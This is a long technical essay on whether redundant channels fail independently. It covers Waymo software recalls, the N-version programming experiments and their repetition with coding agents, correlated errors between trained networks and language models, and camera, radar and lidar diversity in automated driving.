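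Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. In May, one of its cars correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had not kept the order to stop in force while the officer was hidden. Traffic can hide an officer in any city, so this was probably an old flaw. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

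### One fault in every car

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, had already shown how a fleet can repeat a mistake. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* records that a Waymo approached from behind and hit the pickup. A few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Quartz. Nobody was injured.

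Waymo, quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, said its software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different ways. Two independent errors this unusual within minutes would be an extraordinary coincidence, but with identical software, a second collision was quite likely once another car met the same truck from a similar angle. Human drivers can also repeat each other's mistakes, as the five who passed the Austin bus did, but one software release can put the same error in every car that runs it.

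In its recall reports on gates, school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. These are design faults, so every copy of the software contains them. The estimate is not a finding by NHTSA, and it doesn't mean that every car will misbehave.

*Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reported on the first recall, which covered 444 vehicles. The latest covered 4,488. If each car drives as far as before, a fleet ten times larger encounters a rare triggering situation ten times as often. Newer hardware doesn't necessarily help, because the flood recall and both November recalls cover the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. However, the scope of the recalls doesn't show that cars of both generations had failed on the road.

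With shared software, one correction can reach every car. Waymo began installing its fix for towed vehicles nine days after the collisions, and the June update for construction zones took 13 days to reach the whole fleet. But faulty software spreads the same way. Waymo deployed the August 2025 release widely in mid-September, and it caused its first known school bus incident on 22 September.

A fast update also depends on engineers knowing what to correct. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions between Waymo's cars and gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo had identified the weakness before NHTSA began to investigate, and it improved the software in steps. The release Waymo counts as the remedy reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024,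 two years after the first collision.

| Recall | Vehicles | Explanation that fits best | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck, February 2024 | 444 | Old gap | How earlier releases handled the same scene |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Old gap | Collisions per barrier met, by release |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Faulty update, perhaps with an older weakness | Buses met, by city and release |
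| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Old gap or a wetter setting | What Waymo had assumed about deep water |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | New type of road or an old gap | Closures met, by road type and release |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Incomplete fix, later update or new kinds of closure | The June software tested on the autumn closures |
| Officers' hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Old gap | How earlier releases handled a hidden officer |

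None of these recalls clearly documents a system that worked in one city and failed in another because of the city itself. The public record has too little detail to rule this out, particularly for floods. It does show that software can face new conditions within the same city, when the company allows it on a new type of road or changes the predictions that an old feature relies on.

### Crash rates and the case for transfer

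Recall reports list only failures, so they can't show how well the system transfers overall. Crash rates are better for this because they account for miles driven. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, which can happen when mileage grows faster than the number of crashes.

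A crash rate that falls during a rapid expansion is evidence that the driving system can transfer to new cities. If Waymo's cars had crashed far more often in each new city, the overall rate would probably have risen, unless the new cities accounted for only a small share of the miles.

Waymo also claims to be much safer than human drivers. Rivers cites its figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both figures come from Waymo and depend on the human drivers it chose for comparison. A fair benchmark must match the city, the type of road and the severity of the crash. Severity matters partly because people often don't report minor bumps, while robotaxi companies have to report many of theirs.

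A combined figure can also hide a bad result in one city. Suppose a fleet has 90 crashes in 90 million miles in its old cities and 30 crashes in 10 million miles in a new one, an overall rate of 1.2 per million miles. If human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in the old cities and 2 in the new one, their rate for the same mix of miles would be 3.8. The fleet then appears 68 percent safer than human drivers, even though its crash rate in the new city is 50 percent higher than theirs. Anyone deciding whether to launch in another city needs a separate rate for each city, and ideally the rate for the first months after each launch.

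Even a good local crash rate would miss most of the behaviour behind the recent recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the autumn incidents in closed lanes. Rates of traffic violations and entries into closed roads would reveal such problems earlier, and at two million miles a week the data would accumulate quickly.

Waymo's driving system also has parts specific to each city. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* covers a version of Waymo's map as well as a software release, so a correct program with an unsuitable map can still need a recall. NHTSA's questions about school buses also covered how Waymo chooses which roads to map and what operating conditions it sets in each area. Waymo can keep its cars off a road in one city while they use similar roads elsewhere, and it can put a specialist behind the wheel during testing. A good record in a new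 city therefore depends partly on these local choices, and a company that reused only the software could not count on matching it.

Other operators don't yet offer a useful comparison. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amazon's Zoox and Tesla also claim to be safer than human drivers. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, when the car's record was far too short to judge how it would handle a move to a second city.

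California's DMV is letting Waymo continue driverless service on the state's surface streets, where it has most of its experience. Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and its millions of miles on other roads don't substitute for that.

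## Why do redundant channels fail on the same input?

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and stored values, so it fails on a fixed set of inputs. A second copy fails on the same set. If *p* is the probability that the next input belongs to that set, and both copies receive that input in the same state, the probability that both fail is also *p*. With *p* = 0.001, both fail on one input in a thousand. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would give *p*², or one in a million, which is wrong because the failures are not independent. The second copy gives no protection against this kind of fault, as the failure of Ariane 5's identical units showed.

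The program is deterministic, so the uncertainty comes from the deployment, which determines how often each input arrives. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) therefore stress in *Modelling software design diversity* that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment.

One copy of a program can sometimes keep working when an identical copy fails, if their inputs or stored values differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely connected machines and tolerated 82 percent of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures occurred only in a particular state of the operating system, which didn't arise identically on both machines. In an experiment they also cite, Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had caused failures and reran the program. Depending on the fault, it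 failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time. A slight difference helps when a fault affects only a narrow range of values, but not when every value above some limit causes a failure.

### Separately written programs

The obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which a different team writes each channel's program from the same specification. A voter compares the outputs and passes on the majority's answer. Early supporters expected the teams to make unrelated mistakes, so that their programs would fail independently.

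Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow, even if the teams never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write to one specification. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. This measures how difficult *x* is. If two programs are random, separate picks from this population, both fail on a known input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which input will arrive next, so the calculation has to average over all the inputs in the deployment:

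*p* = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance is never negative, so the probability of joint failure is at least *p*². The probability equals *p*² only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

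If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software. Every team of programmers finds it harder to write a correct response to a landing in severe wind shear than to level flight in perfect conditions.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and that neither fails on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times the 0.000001 we would get by assuming that their failures are independent across all inputs. If the same two programs are used where 10 percent of inputs are hard, they fail together with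 probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as often as before.

| Probability per input | 1% of inputs are hard | 10% of inputs are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Two identical copies both fail | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Two separately written versions both fail | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Independent estimate, *p*² | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Separate development is worth having in both deployments, because it makes joint failure ten times rarer than with identical copies. But joint failure is ten times more common after the move, and an engineer who still used the old deployment's estimate, which assumes the channels fail independently, would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000. The failures also look less dependent after the move, because the joint rate is now ten times the independent estimate instead of a hundred times. A fall in the measured dependence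 between two channels therefore doesn't mean the pair has become safer.

Adding versions helps less than the independence formula predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average version fails on 0.02 percent of inputs, and no input makes more than 10 percent of versions fail. A majority vote would need five versions to get its failure probability below one in a billion according to the independence formula, but 17 according to their model. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration, because nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies in real projects.

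Voting can even raise the probability of failure. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a single version fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. Each further pair of versions increases that probability, because most programs get that input wrong and the voter follows the majority.

Identical machines can fail together even when no software is involved. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes in which two pumps of the same type serve an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. He also cites calculations for a system that needs two of its three units to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the units failed independently, each could fail on 1.8 percent of demands. With realistic common causes of failure,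 each could fail on only about 0.5 percent.

Engineers can't use the Eckhardt-Lee formula to calculate the reliability of the pair of programs they have. The formula gives an average over all the pairs that a project might produce, and a particular pair might share every failing input or none. Engineers would also need many versions of the same program to estimate θ. The formula does show that they can't multiply the two failure rates to find how often both programs fail, and that they have to measure the pair.

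### Can different methods do better than independence?

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that deliberately work in different ways, with different programming languages or testing methods, for example. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that a program from each fails on the same input is

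P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and then both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has its own 1 percent of hard inputs, which again cause a failure with probability 0.1. If the two methods have the same hard inputs, the probability that both versions fail is 0.0001, as before. If their hard inputs don't overlap at all, the versions never fail together. They fail together as often as independent versions would when 1 percent of one method's hard inputs are also hard for the other. Matching independence therefore requires two methods with almost no difficulties in common, and changing the programming language may not achieve that if the geometry is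 what makes the inputs hard.

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether writing different programs for redundant channels is worth the effort. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus deliberately did so for the flight controls of its A320, though the aircraft's certification did not rely on this. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. It did use different types of processor.

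Boeing's argument is especially strong for reused software, because separate teams working from the same specification all lack the information it omits. For example, a second team writing the Ariane 5 unit's software from the same specification would also have had no trajectory data.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program separately in Pascal. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, took radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

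The students received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and if such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

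Most of the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the versions had failed independently, each at its observed rate, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance. Shared teaching did not explain it either, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved students from both universities.

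One shared fault involved testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Shared mistakes didn't always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made two or more versions fail together on only eight inputs.

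About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch most individual slips but miss the misunderstandings that programmers share. If so, more testing would improve each version but increase the share of remaining failures that coincide.

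### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, that the programs were tested too little, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that UCLA's own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

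The critics' main evidence was a UCLA experiment in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this in their own experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs. UCLA had published no failure rates for its six versions, so nobody could tell whether they had failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's students had.

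The best answer came from another experiment. A group led by Eckhardt, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs written at four universities with a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Another disagreement was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its versions produce similar errors. If they produce different errors, the voter can at least tell something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it needs to has failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a train can and Ariane 5 could not. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

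The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a poor substitute for industrial software, though their own experiments had the same weakness. Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions did not fail independently on their problem, and that a system of several versions might therefore be less reliable than the theory predicted. Many people assumed they had claimed more, but they did not conclude that N-version programming doesn't work.

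### How much does voting gain?

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the 1986 data to calculate the benefit of majority voting among three versions. An average single version failed on 698 inputs in a million, and an average group of three failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one input in a million.

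The worst version accounts for much of the 19-fold improvement. It failed 9,656 times, mostly on inputs that the other versions handled correctly, so they could nearly always outvote it. Without it, the average number of failures falls to 354 for single versions but only to 32 for groups of three, so the improvement is 11-fold.

Littlewood and colleagues were responding to Les Hatton's 1997 argument that three ordinary versions are a better investment than one excellent version. Hatton assumed that voting brings a larger improvement as the versions become more reliable. The 1986 data supported this assumption overall, though unevenly, but the later 20-version experiment suggested the opposite.

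That experiment also shows how much the benefit of redundancy can depend on operating conditions. The researchers ran the same 20 programs in six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Groups of three failed about half as often as single programs in one condition and 1/64 as often in another. An improvement measured in one deployment is therefore a poor predictor of the improvement in another.

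### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming used to be expensive because each version needed its own programmers. Coding agents, language models with tools for writing and running software, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students. They used the original specification, another set of 200 acceptance tests and another million random inputs.

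One experiment paired each of 23 models with one of five agent systems and used three programming languages, for a total of 69 set-ups. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake affected two of them. The correct method uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents used the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points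 fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

Using different languages and agent systems didn't prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two versions came from different agent systems. When they analysed the Python, Rust and Pascal programs separately, each language had 419 inputs on which at least two versions failed.

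Some failures came instead from the specification, which is ambiguous about how to measure certain angles. In borderline cases, two reasonable readings give different results after rounding. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity, so the repetition may have exposed a weakness they missed. But most of the failures came from the circle mistake, which is an error in geometry.

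Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups that used majority voting. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, so it has a large effect on the average. Without it, a single version fails about 173 times on average.

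The effect on the groups of three has to be reconstructed from the published totals, which almost exactly fit a simple pattern in which 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on 10 more, and no other failures coincide. A group with at least two of the 18 then fails 419 times, because the wrong versions form the majority. The 5,406 such groups account for nearly all of the average of 131 failures per group. Removing the worst version lowers that average only to about 123. Voting then eliminates 29 percent of failures, compared with 66 percent when that version is included.

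| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average single version | 698 | 387 |
| Average group of three | 37 | 131 |
| Average group of three, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
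| Average single version, without the worst one | 354 | 173 |
| Average group of three, without the worst one | 32 | about 123 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but voting improved them much less. The students' mistakes varied, so correct programs could often outvote the wrong ones. But so many agents made the same mistake that the majority was wrong in nearly a third of all groups.

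Voting still protected against picking a bad version. No group of three failed more than 419 times, while one version failed 10,469 times on its own. A developer could have done even better by choosing a program from OpenAI's Codex, since none of its 11 admitted programs failed on any of the million inputs. This supports the case for one good version, but the developer would have needed a reference program and a large set of tests to discover that the Codex programs were better. A project with both could also find and correct the circle mistake.

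The experiment covers a single specification, and Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. They also list shared training data as a possible reason different models fail alike.

### Does the pattern hold for other programs?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 language models, five programming languages and three prompt wordings.

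Researchers compared the tests on which two programs failed. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and the other fails 20, they would share 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 failures on average if their failures were independent. The programs failed together far more often than this. Failures overlapped less between programs from different models than between programs from the same model, but they were still far from independent.

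This comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues tried to limit this effect by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. The cause of the excess matters little to someone choosing redundant channels, because both channels have failed either way.

They also compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. They counted a program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. A single program did so 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91 percent of the time. This was 44 percent of the possible improvement, so independent failures would have raised the figure to roughly 95 percent. With three versions, voting achieved 43 percent. When all the versions came from the same model,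 it achieved less than 30 percent.

The choice of models affected the benefit much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. This fits the repeated Knight and Leveson experiment, in which the circle mistake appeared in all three languages. Contest problems are short and have precise specifications, so these percentages may not apply to a controller that runs for months and stores information between inputs.

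Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. Two programs can reflect the same misunderstanding but fail on different tests because the surrounding code differs, as happened with the students' cosine mistake. So if two channels fail on different inputs in one deployment, engineers can't assume that the faults are unrelated. A new deployment may include inputs that make both channels fail.

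## Do separately trained models or different sensors make failures independent?

Engineers can also make two channels different by giving each channel's trained network its own training data, design, or sensor. Researchers have measured how close each method comes to making failures independent.

The usual measure is the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two channels fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then

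P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The second term plays the same role as the variance of difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 cases and ρ = 0.6, the probability that both fail on the same case is 0.000001 + 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about six in 10,000. If their failures were independent, it would be one in a million.

| Error correlation | Joint failures per million cases | Chance that the second channel fails when the first has failed |
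|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.24 | 241 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it makes joint failure 11 times as common as independence would.

### Networks trained apart on the same task

The figure of 0.6 comes from an experiment in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). The researchers trained pairs of networks to recognise either handwritten letters or objects in tiny colour photographs. They varied whether the two networks shared their training images, their architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method of drawing random starting weights, and ran every combination ten times.

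| What the two networks shared | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, objects | Accuracy, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Images only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of the three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Only separate training images made much difference. The architectures differed by just one layer, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger design differences.

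The lower correlation did not make the pair safer, because the networks with separate images were also less accurate. Applied to the averages, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5 percent for letters, whether the networks share everything or nothing. For objects, the rate rises from about 22 percent when they share everything to about 26 percent when they share nothing. The drop in accuracy is odd, since every network was supposedly trained on half of the available images, and it weakens the comparison. An engineer who chose between pairs of channels by their error correlation could therefore pick the worse pair.

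Even the most separate networks were tested on the same pictures, with labels from the same dataset. A handwritten capital I can look exactly like a lower-case l, and separate training won't help networks tell them apart. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters by how certain the networks were, and found a correlation close to 1 where they were most certain, compared with 0.27 where they were least certain. Wrong labels may explain this result, because if a clear picture is mislabelled, two good networks will both read it correctly and both be marked wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and there were probably few errors among the most certain answers. Still, agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence than it seems.

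Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the dependence by penalising each network during training for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answers. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from 91 to about 72 percent. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to around 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one point, from about 93.5 percent. Neither penalty made the failures independent. Another kind of penalty, tried on groups of networks, produced negative correlations but improved the groups' results less than the first kind had.

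These networks failed on at least one image in twelve, far too often for a safety channel, and the correlation might be different for more reliable ones. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested networks that misread fewer than one handwritten digit in 200. Two of them, which differed only in numerical precision, misread 42 and 39 of 10,000 images. The published totals imply that both were wrong on 27 images, and on 24 of those they gave the same wrong digit. If the failures had been independent, we would expect no shared failures, or at most one. The correlation works out at about 0.67, so failures were still dependent in these more reliable networks.

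That pair shared its training images and nearly all of its design. But a simpler type of network, trained on the same images, also failed on 24 of the 42 images that the first network misread. This suggests that the shared failures come more from the training data or the misread images themselves than from the architecture.

Comparing two networks is still useful. The second network gave a different answer on 18 of the 42 images that the first one got wrong. A machine that stopped at every disagreement would act on 24 wrong answers instead of 42, and it would stop 30 times in 10,000 images.

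Larger differences in architecture have a clearer effect. In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) drew lines across photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The accuracy of a common convolutional network fell from 76 to 35 percent, while that of a transformer, which processes images quite differently, fell from 81 to 61 percent. Mixing architectures also produced more diversity than the other methods they tried, by every measure they used.

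More diversity did not make majority votes more accurate, however. Rosales and colleagues formed all 364 groups of three from 14 models and found that a majority vote was usually less accurate than the group's best member. Two weaker models that share a mistake can outvote a better one. When all three models disagreed, the procedure picked an answer at random. Averaging the models' scores before choosing worked better than voting.

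### Models from different companies

A simple way to try to get diversity is to buy two models from different companies. The largest tests of whether such models fail independently used language models, which aren't controllers, but these tests included far more models than any robotics experiment.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

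This 60 percent covers only the questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and it is not an error correlation of 0.6. It matters because a system that compares its channels gets no warning when they agree on a wrong answer.

In the larger collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Models from different suppliers can share errors too. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

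Some of this agreement probably doesn't come from shared parts. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so 33 percent is too low a baseline. If the answer key itself is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share an error. That would happen more often with accurate models, which might explain part of the link with accuracy.

A newer comparison has a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but doesn't separate their effects. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If three excellent forecasters each give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three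 have an error of 0.7, even if they used entirely different information. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the events being hard to predict, whatever the models have in common.

Separately trained models may fail together if they share pretrained components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that in 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how far separate systems built on the same pretrained components exclude the same people. Robot models can have the same problem, because developers usually fine-tune an existing vision-language model on demonstrations. Two channels could then share one blind spot from the original model and another from the demonstrations.

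Models with different pretraining can fail together just because they were trained on the same demonstrations. In Fei and colleagues' robot-arm tests, π0 and UniVLA failed on 5.8 and 4.8 percent of the unaltered tasks, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 0.3 percent. When the camera was moved, π0 failed on 84.2 percent of tasks and UniVLA on 95.7 percent, so both must have failed on at least 84.2 + 95.7 − 100 = 79.9 percent. The most likely common cause is the LIBERO training data, in which the camera stayed in one position. A robot carrying both models would have had no working backup for most tasks after the camera moved.

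### Cameras, radar and lidar

Different sensors are more likely to fail independently than different networks are, because the sensors respond to different physical effects. A camera needs light from its surroundings, while radar sends out radio waves and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A low sun that blinds a camera has little effect on radar.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, make the general case for diversity. In experiments with ordinary software, a pair of diverse programs failed, on average, 10 to 100 times less often than a single program. They recommend using several sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels, and measuring the correlation between failures where possible instead of assuming independence.

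Gottschalk and colleagues simulated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional handwritten digits, each from a different angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.24, far lower than for networks that saw the same picture. Individual networks were right 70 to 82 percent of the time, and their combined answer 89 percent. Doran and Reif found something similar with a single network. It misread 11 eights, but could read each one once they had rotated the image far enough.

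The failures still weren't independent. All five networks were wrong on about 3 percent of digits. If their failures had been independent, this would have been about 0.1 percent, the product of their individual error rates. Five views of one digit are less diverse than a camera and a radar, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the correlation between real sensors. But it does show that giving each channel a different input can help more than training each one separately.

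Mobileye, which developed the following-distance rule discussed earlier, makes the best-known claim of independence for real sensors. It has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each meant to support driving without the other. Mobileye calls this True Redundancy and argues that the two systems fail for largely unrelated reasons, so each can be tested separately to a much less demanding standard than the whole car must meet.

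Even a small correlation makes joint failure much more common. Suppose each system fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, that rises to about once in a million hours, and with the 0.24 from the digit experiment, to once in about 42,000 hours. Mobileye's real correlation may be much lower, but it would have to be no higher than about 0.0001 for multiplying the two failure rates to be roughly right.

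A figure that low is doubtful because both systems can fail for the same reason. Thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar. A lorry between the car and a pedestrian hides the pedestrian from both, much as passing traffic hid an officer from a Waymo's sensors in 2026. Both perception systems also need a definition of an obstacle, and if the same engineers decide that shallow debris doesn't count, both will ignore it. The steps after perception are often shared too. The Waymo that drove into a flooded road had detected the water, so a second sensor system would not have stopped it.

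Bloomfield and colleagues describe a self-driving golf cart whose safety monitor relied on lidar to cover the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly, a problem their simulator had not revealed. Relying on the two sensors to cover for each other meant making an assumption about where each could detect obstacles.

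Retraining can also undo diversity that was real at first. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorted computer network traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but of 170,603 test sessions, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. They warn that the same thing could happen to a camera network paired with a lidar, though they didn't observe it. Suppose the camera network is wrong in 1,000 of 100,000 scenes and the lidar in 100 others. Retraining halves the network's errors to 500, but 20 of these are new and fall among the lidar's 100, so both sensors now fail together in 20 scenes, where before there were none.

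The effect of a second channel also depends on the rule for combining the two. If a car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both do, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Requiring both channels to agree before braking reduces false alarms but makes the car miss more obstacles. Showing that two sensors make a car safer therefore requires specifying the rule and counting both kinds of error.

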